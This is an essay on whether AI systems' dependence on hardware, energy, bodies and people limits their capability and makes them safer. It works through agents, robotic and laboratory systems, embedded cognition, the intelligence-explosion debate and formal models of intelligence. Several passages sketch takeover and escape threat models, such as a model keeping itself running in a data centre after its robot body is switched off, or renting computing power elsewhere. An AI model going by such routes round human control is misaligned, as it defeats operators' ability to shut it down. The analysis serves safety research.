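# Physical embedding as a limit on AI capability and as a safety property

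## Background: AI systems, bodies and kinds of limit

Physical embedding is the dependence of an AI system on particular hardware, bodies, energy, materials, time and people. Every AI system depends on some of these. A chatbot needs computer chips and electricity. A warehouse robot needs charged batteries and a floor its wheels can grip. An AI system that designs drugs needs a person or machine to mix the chemicals and wait for the result. Some philosophers, engineers and AI researchers infer that this dependence limits what even a very capable system can achieve, and that the limit makes AI safer.

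Physical embedding is a broader term than embodied AI, which means AI that senses and acts through a machine of its own, such as a robot or a driverless car. A chatbot has no body, but it is still physically embedded in data centres and power lines.

### The systems

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Developers train it on huge amounts of text until it can continue a text well. It answers questions piece by piece. The leading models also take in images. They count as general-purpose AI, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks.

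On its own, a language model only returns output to whoever asked. Developers make it the core of an agent, a system that pursues a task over many steps, by connecting it to tools and running it in a loop. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on controlling what agents may do, sorts tools into functions that gather information, such as reading an email, and functions that cause side effects, such as executing a bank transfer. A control program called the harness gives the model the task and the record of events so far. The model outputs the next tool call as text, and the harness carries it out and adds the result to the record. The cycle repeats until the model's output marks the task as complete.

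Robots can work in much the same way, with a body among the agent's tools. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes how Google DeepMind divides the work between two models. A reasoning model observes the room, breaks a request into steps and tracks progress, while a vision-language-action model moves the body. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) strictly defines the second type as a model that takes in images and an instruction in ordinary language and directly generates the robot's control commands. This excludes systems that only choose from a set of ready-made movements. In Parada's example, a humanoid robot told to put a watering can in the green bin on the bottom shelf walks to a table, picks up the can, steps over to the shelves and places it in the bin. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, explain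 that developers can declare the movement model as a tool for the reasoning model, which can also call Google Search as a tool.

A language model can also direct laboratory experiments. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes self-driving laboratories, which combine automated equipment with algorithms that use accumulated results to select the next experiments. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports one example, in which the company connected GPT-5 to the biotechnology firm Ginkgo Bioworks' cloud laboratory, an automated laboratory that users operate remotely through software. The model designed a batch of chemical mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, robots mixed and measured them, and the model used the data to design the next batch. Six rounds covered more than 36,000 mixtures. Before each experiment, a program checked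 that the robots could physically perform it, because a model can easily propose an experiment that no machine can carry out. People still handled the reagents and oversaw improvements to the protocol.

The designers of such a laboratory choose how much freedom the model has. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and Katzenburg (2026) let an agent choose measurements, interpret the data and flag failed experiments, but only within limits that people had set for the whole series. Any operation that changed the state of the equipment also required an authorisation check. Connecting models to laboratory equipment is becoming routine. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic previewed a common driver for laboratory and factory devices, software that lets an agent send simple commands such as "get temperature" and "set temperature" to machines from different makers. The driver also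 gives the agent the safety limits for each machine.

Chatbots and most agents are software-only systems, meaning that all their outputs are digital. They still run on physical computers. A trained model is a file of numbers, and producing each word takes a great deal of arithmetic on those numbers. The chips that do the arithmetic need power, cooling, a building and people to replace failed parts. But a software-only system is not tied to any one body, because people can copy the file to another set of suitable machines and run it there. The computer that steers a robot may also be in a different city from the robot's body. But many uses cannot tolerate network delays or a lost connection, so Google DeepMind makes a separate model that runs on the robot itself, Parada writes.

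### Working out, doing and harming

Discussions of AI risk often run together what a system can work out, what it can do and what harm it can cause.

The answers, plans and designs a system can produce are distinct from the changes it can make in the world with the tools and permissions it has. Zhu and Cai (2026) build this distinction into their definition of an agent in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*. They write a system as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment in which it acts and U the user or institution that delegates authority to it. Improving M does not by itself change the other three. Zhu and Cai point out that a model can reason well but have no authority to act, and that somebody can give a weak model broad credentials.

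A system can also gain abilities while its model stays the same. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) call these "non-model gains" in *Position*. One kind comes from better tools, and another from access to restricted data or hardware. A third, which they call embodiment gain, comes from connecting a model to sensors and motors, which shifts its capabilities from the informational to the physical. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI draws a similar distinction. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, the code has companies consider a model's capabilities, its propensities (such as a tendency to make things up) and its affordances (such as access to tools) when they look for sources of risk.

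The harm a system can do is separate from how much it computes, because harm depends on what the system's actions affect, who is defending it and whether anyone can undo the damage. A simple program that opens and closes a valve in a chemical plant computes almost nothing but could kill people, while a system that proves difficult theorems on a sealed computer may never hurt anyone. Physical action also makes ordinary mistakes more serious. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* observes that a false sentence is undesirable, whereas a wrong command to laboratory equipment can break the equipment, waste scarce materials or create a safety hazard.

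A system can also have physical effects that it could not produce itself, because people act on its output. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much more people achieve with AI help than without it. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) measured uplift on a harmless task. Eight of the company's researchers, none of them a robotics expert, formed two teams and tried to program robot dogs to fetch beach balls. The team with access to Anthropic's model Claude took about half as long as the team without it. People did the physical work in this experiment, and they could do the same for a harmful task.

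### Ceilings and bottlenecks

Limits come in two kinds. The first, a ceiling, is a limit that no amount of money, time or intelligence can remove. For example, no phone company can cut the delay from London to Sydney below about 57 milliseconds along the Earth's surface, because light takes that long to cover the 17,000 kilometres and no signal travels faster than light.

A bottleneck is a current limit that investment, invention or time can remove. A supermarket with only one till open has a bottleneck, and opening a second shortens the queue.

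A single delay often contains both kinds of limit. The real call to Sydney takes longer than 57 milliseconds because light moves about a third more slowly through ordinary glass fibre than through empty space, cables take detours, and equipment along the way adds delay. Engineers can reduce all of that extra time, but they can't get below 57 milliseconds. When something is slow or expensive today, we therefore need to estimate how much of the delay or expense would remain after a determined effort to remove it.

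People are paid to make such efforts. OpenAI writes of its protein experiment that in much of life science "the bottleneck is iteration", meaning the cycle of trying something and learning from the result. It describes automated laboratories as a way to remove that constraint. The waiting that remained after every such improvement would set the ceiling, which is much harder to calculate for a biology laboratory than for a telephone line.

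### The argument from physical embedding

The case that physical embedding is a source of safety tends to appear in scattered remarks about the speed of light, slow experiments or clumsy robots. These remarks can be reconstructed as a single argument with five premises.

1. Every AI system depends on a physical environment.
2. That dependence limits what the system can achieve.
3. The limits lie below the level of grave harm. They stop the system before it could, for instance, kill people in very large numbers or permanently take control away from them.
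4. The limits stay there as AI and industry improve.
5. People, and not the system, control the limits.

The conclusion is that physical embedding is a safety property, meaning a constraint that prevents a stated harm under stated conditions, whatever the system's goals are. Much of the argument's appeal is that people could rely on such a constraint even if they doubt that developers can give an AI system the right goals or find out which goals it has.

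The first premise is hard to dispute because software runs on physical hardware. The second is a stronger claim, supported in part by embedded cognition, the view that what a thinking system can do depends heavily on its environment. But neither premise is about harm, so a person could accept both and still expect a catastrophe, just as one can accept that every car has a top speed and still expect fatal crashes. The third premise therefore has to compare what a system can achieve with what it would need to achieve to do grave harm. Showing that a system's capability is finite does not show that it falls below that threshold.

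The difference between ceilings and bottlenecks begins to matter at the fourth premise. Unlike a ceiling, which is fixed by definition, a bottleneck lasts only if nobody removes it. Anyone whose argument relies on a bottleneck therefore needs to give a reason to think that nobody will.

The fifth premise needs a slightly generous reading to cover limits that nobody controls, such as the speed of light. For safety purposes such a limit is fine, since the system cannot raise it either. The premise matters for bottlenecks, because somebody can lift them and it makes a difference who does. An operator who can cut the power to a data centre controls such a bottleneck for as long as the system inside has no other supply.

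The argument may also hold for some harms but not others. For example, the obstacles that would keep a system from secretly building a factory might do nothing to keep it from emptying bank accounts.

### One model in three settings

Suppose the operators of a capable model first keep it on an isolated computer, then give it internet access and money, and then add a robot, all without changing the model itself.

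On the isolated computer, the model has no network connection and no tools that reach outside the machine. A person types questions and reads the answers. The model can work out whatever its training and the computer's speed allow, but it can only put text on a screen. It can cause harm only if a reader follows its advice or the isolation has a flaw. Its physical dependence is easy to see because it runs on one machine, which needs electricity and which a person nearby can unplug.

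Internet access and money mainly change what the system can do. They also add to what it can work out, since it can look things up and pay for experiments. In Project Vend, a real example of this setting, Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in its office with a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claude could search the web for products and email requests for physical help, and employees of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, restocked the shelves. Within a year the experiment had grown into AI-run stores and cafes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*).

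One of the stores is Andon Market in San Francisco. Its owners gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* (2026). The trade publication Blooloop adds that Luna had a corporate credit card, a phone number, email, internet access and a view through the security cameras. It had no body, so it posted job listings, held interviews by phone and hired people. Such a system can get shelves stacked or parcels moved as long as somebody will do the work for pay. If its permissions allow, it can also rent computers elsewhere. It still depends on the physical world, but that dependence is spread over many suppliers and workers, none of whom needs to know what the others are doing.

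A robot lets a model apply force without going through an employee who might ask a question or refuse. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes a modest case from the second round of a robot-dog experiment. A researcher plugged a laptop running a newer Claude model into the robot, entered the first prompt and approved commands, while the model wrote the code. The model finished four tasks in under ten minutes. Earlier human teams had needed about three hours with an older Claude and six hours without it. The model could also walk the robot behind a beach ball and knock the ball towards the starting point, but it didn't have enough control to bring the ball all the way back.

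A body adds dependencies that the other two settings lack, such as battery charge, grip and joint wear. Physical mistakes are also harder to undo because, as Zhu and Cai note, there is no general physical equivalent of restoring a software system from a saved copy. A robot is always in a particular place, where people can see it, fence it in or switch it off. But if the robot takes its instructions from a model over a network, switching it off stops only the body, and the model can keep running in a data centre with its internet connection and bank account.

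## Embedded cognition and what it implies about limits

The second premise, that dependence on an environment limits what a system can achieve, draws much of its support from embedded cognition. The people who developed this view wanted to explain how humans, animals and simple robots manage as well as they do. Their texts are less clear about how much more these systems could achieve.

### Simon's ant and Brooks's robots

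Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped found AI research, described an ant crossing a beach in "The Psychology of Thinking", a chapter of *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969). The ant climbs a small dune at an angle, goes round a pebble and stops to exchange information with another ant. Drawn on paper, its path is a series of irregular angles, which someone who saw only the drawing might take for the track of a skier or a sailing boat, or even for a student's search for a geometry proof. The path is complicated because the beach is. Simon thought an ant-sized machine with a few simple rules, such as going round whatever it can't climb, would behave much the same way.

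Simon then replaced "ant" with "man". He proposed that human behaviour looks complex largely because human surroundings are complex, and that only a few built-in properties of the mind limit how well people can fit their thinking to a problem. He qualified this claim by confining it to thinking, leaving out "glands and viscera", and by counting a person's memory as part of the environment.

Whether memory counts as part of the environment matters for limits. If it does, so does everything a person has learned, and Simon held that people can keep improving what they learn by inventing better methods and remembering them. On his account, then, much of the environment can grow.

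Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, applied a similar idea to building robots. Most AI researchers at the time wanted a robot to reason about its surroundings using an internal description of them. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) argued that a robot can do without most of this if it senses the world often enough, because "the world is its own best model", always up to date and missing no detail.

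His robot Herbert wandered around offices collecting empty soda cans. A laser system lined the robot up with a can but sent no message to the arm. The arm's program monitored the wheels and started the arm moving once they stopped. The fingers closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between them, so a person could hand Herbert a can and the robot would grip it and pull back its arm as if it had found the can itself.

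Brooks also made a stronger claim, the physical grounding hypothesis. It holds that an intelligent system needs representations grounded in the physical world through sensors and motors, and that typed input and output don't count. He argued partly from evolution. Life took about three billion years to get from single cells to insects, whereas people invented writing less than 5,000 years ago, so he inferred that reasoning and language are fairly simple once a creature can move around and perceive. He called the hypothesis empirical, so the later success of systems with typed input and output counts as evidence about it.

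### One sum, four theories

The philosopher Andy Clark brought this kind of robotics together with psychology and philosophy. *Being There* (Clark, 1998) traces the picture of a mind interwoven with body and world back to the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. The book locates the roots of intelligence in "the tuning of basic responses to a real world" (quoted in Hooker's review, also titled *Being There*) rather than in the handling of language-like data.

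Clark's book belongs to a family of views that philosophers often call "4E" cognition, for embodied, embedded, extended and enactive. The four are easy to confuse. To tell them apart, suppose a woman multiplies 47 by 86 on paper. She writes 282 (6 × 47), then 3,760 (80 × 47), and adds them to get 4,042.

Defenders of embodied cognition emphasize the body's role in thinking. A person may first learn numbers on her fingers, and people probably count in tens because they have ten fingers. Wheeler (2013), in *Is Cognition Embedded or Extended?*, considers the stronger claim that people who gesture are sometimes literally thinking with their hands.

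On the embedded view, the paper matters because it stores the 282 while she works out the 3,760, so she never has to hold both numbers in mind. The thinking still happens in her head, but the paper makes it much easier.

On the extended view, the paper is part of her thinking as long as she uses it in the right way. Clark and David Chalmers made this view famous in "The Extended Mind" (1998), and pen-and-paper multiplication is one of their examples. In a passage that organism.earth reproduces, they describe the brain as performing some of the operations while the person does the rest by manipulating things outside it.

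Enactivists, such as Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), would dispute that she is processing an inner picture of the problem. They think her understanding is the activity of writing, looking and writing again, done by a living creature with a stake in the result.

Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, argues for going no further than the embedded view, which he defines as the claim that thinking depends "very heavily, in hitherto unexpected ways" on outside props and on the structure of the surroundings. His example is a man who wants to speak to his best friend, the only other person in the room. The man could compare everything he sees with a detailed memory of his friend, but it is easier to look for the only other living thing in the room.

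Rupert warns against concluding that an object is part of thinking just because thinking depends on it. A historian can't fully understand Germany's invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy of the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion.

He also criticizes Clark and Chalmers's best-known example, an imaginary man with Alzheimer's disease named Otto who keeps addresses in a notebook. They count the notebook's contents as his beliefs, partly because he always has it to hand, can consult it easily and trusts it. Rupert objects that, by those tests, anyone with a telephone already believes every number that directory assistance could supply. Clark and Chalmers have a further test that would rule this out, which is that Otto must have consciously accepted the information at some point. But Rupert thinks this test makes the conscious organism special again, which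 fits the embedded view better. He prefers that view because it explains the same facts with less change to existing ideas about the mind.

Whether a laboratory is part of an AI system's mind or merely a tool matters less for the system's limits than one might expect, because people can take the laboratory away or build a better one in either case. The embedded view, which treats the laboratory as a tool, is still more convenient because it keeps the system separate from the things it depends on, so one can ask who controls them.

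"Embedded agency" is a different subject from embedded cognition, despite the similar name. Standard models of rational choice place the agent outside its world and safe from it, like a person playing a video game. In their essay "Embedded Agency" (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant consider an agent that is smaller than its world, made of the same parts, and open to being changed by it. Such an agent can't contain a complete model of the world, because the world includes the agent. It may also have to reason about altering itself or building a successor. Demski and Garrabrant ask how such an agent should reason, whereas Simon and Rupert ask how much an agent's surroundings contribute to its thinking. Being smaller than the world limits what an agent can predict, but it doesn't tell us how much the agent can do with an incomplete model, since people have done a lot with incomplete models.

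### What Tetris players do with their hands

The clearest experimental case of the environment helping with thought comes from the video game Tetris. Shapes made of four squares fall down a screen, and the player slides and turns each one to fit it among those already at the bottom. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, studied a version in which a piece fell one square every 200 milliseconds at the start of a game and every 100 milliseconds at top speed. They wrote a program, RoboTetris, that chooses a spot for each piece and then makes only the moves needed to get there, as one would expect a good player to do with so little time.

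People play differently, making moves that take a piece away from where it will end up or turn it further than needed. Kirsh and Maglio call such moves epistemic actions, physical actions whose main function is to improve thinking by reducing memory use, mental steps or errors. A player can turn a piece on the screen to see whether it fits instead of imagining the turn, or push a piece against the wall and count squares back from there to be sure of the column. Sliding a piece left and back again may teach the player something, even though its only effect on the game is lost time.

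*The Benefits of Epistemic Action Outweigh the Costs*, a later paper by Maglio, Wenger and Copeland, described such extra turns as routine among experts. Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray disagreed in *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise* (2011). They collected 173 games from 59 players, mostly at tournaments they held at a fan convention. The players' best qualifying scores ran from 867 to 236,305, which the researchers argued was a much wider range of skill than in the earlier research. By their loosest tests, epistemic actions became more common as beginners improved, then rarer as they improved further. By every test, the best players made few of them.

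Epistemic actions are difficult to count, because a player who slides a piece to the wall and back may simply have changed their mind. Destefano and colleagues accept that such actions exist. If they are right about the trend, players rely on the screen while they are learning and later do more of the work in their heads. This makes it harder to infer a lasting limit from a present dependence, which may shrink as skill grows.

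People also change their surroundings in ways that last. Kirsh and Maglio give the example of partly sorting nuts and bolts before assembling something. The sorting takes time once and then makes every later search quicker. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins applied the same idea to Simon's beach by replacing the single ant with a community of ants that has a history (reposted as *Distributed Cognition and how Ants Navigate*, 2020). Once earlier ants have worn paths to food, a later ant can find it faster without being any cleverer.

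An agent that can rebuild its surroundings can therefore raise its own limits. People did this with writing, microscopes and computers. A software agent does this on a small scale when it writes a program to check its own work and reuses that program the next day.

### Chollet, Yudkowsky and the intelligence explosion

The AI researcher François Chollet argued that dependence on the environment limits AI. His essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" (2017) disputes the scenario in which an AI system designs a better one, which designs a better one still, until AI has far surpassed human intelligence within a short time. Chollet called intelligence situational, meaning that it always belongs to a system that includes a body, an upbringing, a culture and tools. Improving the brain alone therefore achieves little, he argued, just as speeding up the conveyor belt doesn't by itself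 raise a factory's output. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had written about such scenarios for years, responded to the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Chollet began by denying that general intelligence exists, citing the "no free lunch" theorem. It states that no problem-solving method beats random chance when averaged over all possible problems. Predicting coin flips is a simple example. If every possible sequence of heads and tails is equally likely, then even after a thousand heads in a row, half of the possible continuations begin with heads, so every prediction method is right half the time on average.

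Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but argues that it doesn't matter, because the real world has regularities. If coins can be biased, Laplace's rule of succession does better than chance. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next flip a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) of coming up heads. With 150 heads and 75 tails, that is 151/227, or about two thirds. The rule works for a coin with any bias, so it is more general than a rule that always predicts a 73% chance of heads. A person is more general still, because they would notice a repeating pattern of heads, tails, tails, whereas Laplace's rule would only converge on a one-third probability of heads. So some methods can be more general than others in a world like ours, even though none is best in every conceivable world.

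Yudkowsky is right that the theorem does not support Chollet's argument. If it ruled out AI more general than people, it would also rule out people being more general than octopuses. But people are more general, since they can do things octopuses can't, such as walk on the Moon.

Chollet's next examples are a human brain placed in an octopus's body, which might never learn to use eight limbs, and children who grow up outside human society and don't develop normal human intelligence. Yudkowsky replies that even if a mind needs some experience of its surroundings, it may not need much. If an AI system took three days to learn to use an octopus's body, he asks, "So what?" He argues that humans evolved in the company of other people, so there was no selection pressure for brains that develop normally without it, but an engineer might be able to build a mind that does.

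He also points to AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed everything people had learned about the board game Go after three days of playing against itself. The example is weaker than he suggests. The rules of Go are short and complete, so a computer can play millions of games without interacting with the outside world, but nobody has a complete set of rules for a human cell. The writer Kevin Kelly makes a related point in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium. Kelly calls the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism", and objects that nobody could work out how the body works just by reading everything already published and thinking about it.

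Chollet also argued that if brainpower were decisive, people with exceptionally high IQs would have taken over the world. Yudkowsky answered that humans all have much the same brain, so the differences among them are weak evidence of what a very different mind could do. The cleverest chimpanzee never built a rocket, but it doesn't follow that no human could. This refutes Chollet's inference, though it leaves open how much more than humans an AI system could do.

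Chollet argued that civilisation builds AI, with its books, computers and countless researchers, and that no single system could match it. Yudkowsky disagrees, citing the chess champion Garry Kasparov, who won a game against thousands of people coordinating their moves online. Yudkowsky thinks adding human brains together is inefficient because people exchange ideas so slowly.

He then imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster, and who can use computers but can't run new physics or biology experiments. He suggests that progress might speed up by a factor of only 50. The numbers are just an illustration, but in this example the rest of the system cancels out 95% of the extra speed. This partly supports Chollet's argument, though the researchers would still make fifty years of progress in one year.

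The last dispute is about the pace of self-improvement. Chollet argues that science and industry already improve themselves, but progress at a roughly steady rate because whenever one part of the system improves, another becomes a bottleneck. Yudkowsky points to the world economy, which has grown exponentially because people keep finding ways around shortages. He broadly agrees that recent scientific progress has been steady, but blames human bureaucracy, which a single AI system might not have.

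The computer scientist Boaz Barak takes a position between them in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017). He agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone has rarely made individuals influential. But he thinks science has been accelerating, because physics helps people build computers and computers help them do physics.

Several parts of Chollet's case hold up. Any AI system needs information from the world it acts in, a faster mind still has to wait for the slow parts of a project, and intelligence is not the same as power. These are good reasons to expect an intelligence explosion to be slower and more uneven than in its simplest versions, but they don't establish the claim in his title that one is impossible.

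Experts still disagree about whether automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, warn that it could, as Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close*. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) argues the sceptical side.

### From dependence to a limit

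Chollet's argument and the argument from physical embedding share a step, from "the system depends on its environment" to "the environment limits the system". If a system depends on its environment, what it can achieve changes when the environment changes. But we can't infer from this how much it can achieve, just as we can't infer a car's top speed from the fact that it needs fuel.

A limit on the agent also has to cover the environments it could move to or build. If R(a) is the set of these environments, the agent's limit is the highest value of C(a, e) for any e in R(a). For example, a mathematician in a cell without paper can do little, but we would not call that the limit of what she can do if she will be released soon. R depends on a because a more capable agent can usually reach or build better environments. Improving the agent may therefore raise the limit both by letting it do more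 in its present surroundings and by letting it obtain better ones.

To set a limit at a particular level, the second premise therefore needs an account of what bounds R. Physics bounds R for every agent. Yudkowsky grants that no mind can expand faster than light or use more atoms than there are, but he calls it a fallacy to conclude that whatever is bounded is harmless. A supernova's heat is finite, for example, but a fireproof suit won't protect against it. Operators can impose a much lower bound by keeping a model on an isolated computer, but then the isolation sets the limit and the theory of cognition adds nothing. The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett has tried to derive a bound formally from embeddedness itself. In the other texts, embedded cognition supports only the weak form of the premise, that every system has some limit.

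### Whether general intelligence needs a body

Embedded cognition would set a more definite limit on software-only systems if general intelligence required a body. Brooks's physical grounding hypothesis comes close to this claim, and Bakshi (2026) restates part of it in *What General Intelligence Requires*. Bakshi lists 23 constraints on general intelligence and argues that making models larger will never satisfy them all. One is symbol grounding, the requirement that a system's internal symbols connect to something besides other symbols.

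Bakshi, a lawyer, draws support for this requirement from four disciplines. AI researchers have long asked what, if anything, ties a model's symbols to the world. Some researchers who study human thought hold that people build concepts from bodily contact with the things words refer to. In law, an agent whose words had no tie to the shared world could not be a witness or sign a contract. In economics, markets can't coordinate people through representations that don't refer to real conditions.

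Bakshi defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire and use skills in any domain, given enough time and information. Bakshi keeps a constraint on the list only if a system without that property would fail in some substantial class of domains. The test is sensible, but Bakshi acknowledges that it is hard to apply when humans are the only known example of general intelligence, because it is difficult to distinguish what any intelligence would need from what people happen to have.

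Grounding is also a weaker requirement than having a body. A camera, a thermometer or the results of a laboratory experiment connect a model to the world. Even a model trained only on text has an indirect connection, because people with bodies wrote the text.

Current models are strong evidence against the claim that advanced reasoning needs a body. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) lists announcements from one week in November 2026. An Anthropic mathematician working with Claude released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture about the difficulty of computation. A historian used an OpenAI model to identify the likely artist of an anonymous 1808 sketchbook in 22 minutes.

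Chollet created ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning that uses grid puzzles to measure how efficiently a system picks up new skills. A system built by Yi-Chia Chen has won the test's first Grand Prize with a score of 91.25% on hidden puzzles, according to EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*.

Brooks expected reasoning to come easily once machines could move and perceive well. Developers got reasoning first, from text, while robots still struggle with many everyday handling tasks. This doesn't prove that a system without a body could master every domain. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* cautions against inferring broad ability from excellence at one kind of task, and against treating a few odd failures as proof that a system lacks general intelligence.

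Bakshi may be right that full generality needs more than software can have, but a system can do grave harm without being fully general. Even a simple program could do so if it controlled a valve in a chemical plant.

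## Bennett's formal argument that AI will be safer but more limited

Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, draws a conclusion about AI safety directly from embodied and embedded cognition. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023), he builds a mathematical model in which thinking is part of the environment and uses it to derive an upper bound on intelligence. He concludes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can adapt about as widely as people can, "will be safer, but more limited, than theorised". By "theorised" he means the theory of AIXI, an idealised agent that many researchers had treated as the upper limit of intelligence.

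### AIXI and its reference machine

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI, a theoretical agent, in 2000. AIXI acts, receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and acts again, always choosing the action with the highest expected reward. It starts with no knowledge of its surroundings, so it gives some probability to every environment that a computer program could describe, with more for simpler environments. If the shortest program for an environment is K bits long, the environment's starting weight is 2^−K. As observations come in, AIXI shifts probability towards the environments whose programs predicted them. No real computer can run AIXI, because no program can work out K in every case, but researchers have built approximations.

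The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A language with a built-in command for Fibonacci numbers can produce the first hundred in one line, while a language without one needs a longer program. In the theory of AIXI, a "reference machine" (formally, a universal Turing machine) serves as the language. For an agent that only makes predictions, the choice of machine hardly matters, because switching machines changes the number of errors by at most a fixed amount.

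Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of reference machine can matter greatly for an agent that acts. They constructed a reference machine that gives a very high starting probability to a trap. As long as the agent follows some fixed routine, the trap produces the same observations as an ordinary environment, so nothing the agent observes can count against it. If the agent ever departs from the routine, its reward drops to zero forever.

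Suppose the trap has a probability of 91%. Departing from the routine then has an expected reward of at most about 0.09, because there is only a 9% chance that even a perfect result is available. AIXI will therefore stick to any routine with an expected reward above 0.1, even a very bad one. In a game that gives 1 point for each correctly predicted bit, AIXI would keep to a routine that gets every third bit right and averages a third of a point per bit, although random guessing would average half a point. There is also a reference machine on which doing nothing comes close to the highest possible intelligence score.

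Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, because whether it is optimal depends on the reference machine. They regarded the machines in their proofs as unnatural, but nobody had found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Exploring more can make an agent less dependent on the reference machine. BayesExp, for example, approaches the best possible average performance whatever the machine, but it has to take actions it rates as probably very harmful or dangerous. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) likewise notes that a bad choice of starting weights can keep AIXI from ever acting optimally, and that more exploration reduces the problem.

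### Software as a mind without a body

Bennett thinks AIXI's problem comes from a mistake common in AI research. He writes an AI system's performance as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the software, f₂ is whatever interprets the software, such as a computer, and f₃ is the environment, which determines whether the system has succeeded. Changing f₂ or f₃ can change the performance even if f₁ stays the same. He therefore argues that it makes no sense to call software optimal on its own.

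René Descartes held that mind and body are different substances that interact through the brain's pineal gland. Bennett argues that AI researchers make a similar mistake by treating software as the mind, hardware as the body and a Turing machine as the gland that connects them. He calls this mistake "computational dualism". His alternative draws on enactivism and treats software, hardware and surroundings as a single system.

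Bennett is right that performance depends on the whole system. A chess program that has ten seconds per move will usually play better on a faster computer. But the reference machine in Leike and Hutter's proofs is a way of setting the agent's starting probabilities, not a piece of hardware. Programmers could give an approximation of AIXI the same starting probabilities on any computer powerful enough to run it. The proofs therefore show that an agent's success depends on its initial assumptions, not that its abilities depend on one particular body. In practice, people routinely move trained models from one set of chips to another.

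### A machine that can express three facts

Bennett's model uses only a few terms, which a sorting machine with a conveyor belt, an arm and a lamp can illustrate.

A state is a way the world can be, and Φ is the set of all states. This example has four states, Φ = {1, 2, 3, 4}. In state 1, a parcel is on the belt, the arm is moving and the lamp is lit. Only one of these is true in each of the other states. The parcel is on the belt in state 2, the arm is moving in state 3, and the lamp is lit in state 4.

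A declarative program is anything that is true in some states and false in the others. Bennett represents it by the set of states in which it is true, so any subset f ⊆ Φ is a declarative program. "A parcel is on the belt" is a = {1, 2}, "the arm is moving" is b = {1, 3}, and "the lamp is lit" is c = {1, 4}. With four states, there are 2⁴ = 16 declarative programs, and P is the set of all of them.

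A vocabulary, v, is the set of declarative programs that a given body or machine can express. The sorting machine can express three of the sixteen programs, so v = {a, b, c}. A statement is a set of programs from the vocabulary that can be true together, such as {a, b}. A completion of a statement is any statement that contains all of its programs, including the statement itself. For example, {b} has four completions: {b}, {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, b, c}. E with a subscript stands for a set of completions.

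A task consists of a set of inputs, I, and a set of correct outputs, O, which are completions of the inputs. Suppose the only input is {a} and the correct outputs are {a, b} and {a, b, c}. This means the arm should move when there is a parcel, and the lamp doesn't matter.

A policy, π, is a statement that restricts which completions the machine may choose. It is correct if it leaves exactly the correct outputs, that is, if E_I ∩ E_π = O. The input {a} has four completions: {a}, {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, b, c}. Only two policies leave exactly the two correct ones: {b}, "the arm is moving", and {a, b}, "a parcel is on the belt and the arm is moving".

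The weakness of a policy is the number of completions it allows, |E_π|. The policy {b} allows 4 and {a, b} allows 2, so {b} is weaker. Weakness is an advantage because a weaker policy rules out less and so may suit more tasks.

Utility measures how much room a task leaves for choosing a weaker policy. It is the weakness of the weakest correct policy minus the number of correct outputs, or max(|E_π| − |O|) over all correct policies. For the sorting machine it is 4 − 2 = 2.

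If the machine can no longer express anything about the lamp, c is unavailable and the only correct output is {a, b}. The policy {b} then has only two completions, {b} and {a, b}, and utility falls to 2 − 1 = 1, so the more limited body leaves less room to generalise.

However, the best policy is {b} in both cases. Bennett acknowledges that beyond a certain point a bigger vocabulary can raise utility just by adding completions, without changing which policies are weakest. Losing b would have been much worse than losing c, because without b the machine could express neither correct output and so could not do the task.

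### The upper bound and its assumptions

Bennett's main result, Proposition 1, concerns a task described without reference to any particular body. He claims that the most intelligent way to handle such a task is to choose the vocabulary that maximises utility and then the weakest correct policy in that vocabulary. He uses "intelligence" to mean the ability to generalise from few examples.

The proof starts from an earlier paper's result that the weakest policy that fits the known examples is the most likely to fit a larger task. It then compares vocabularies by their utility, which is highest when the vocabulary is P, the set of all declarative programs. For the sorting machine, that would mean all sixteen programs.

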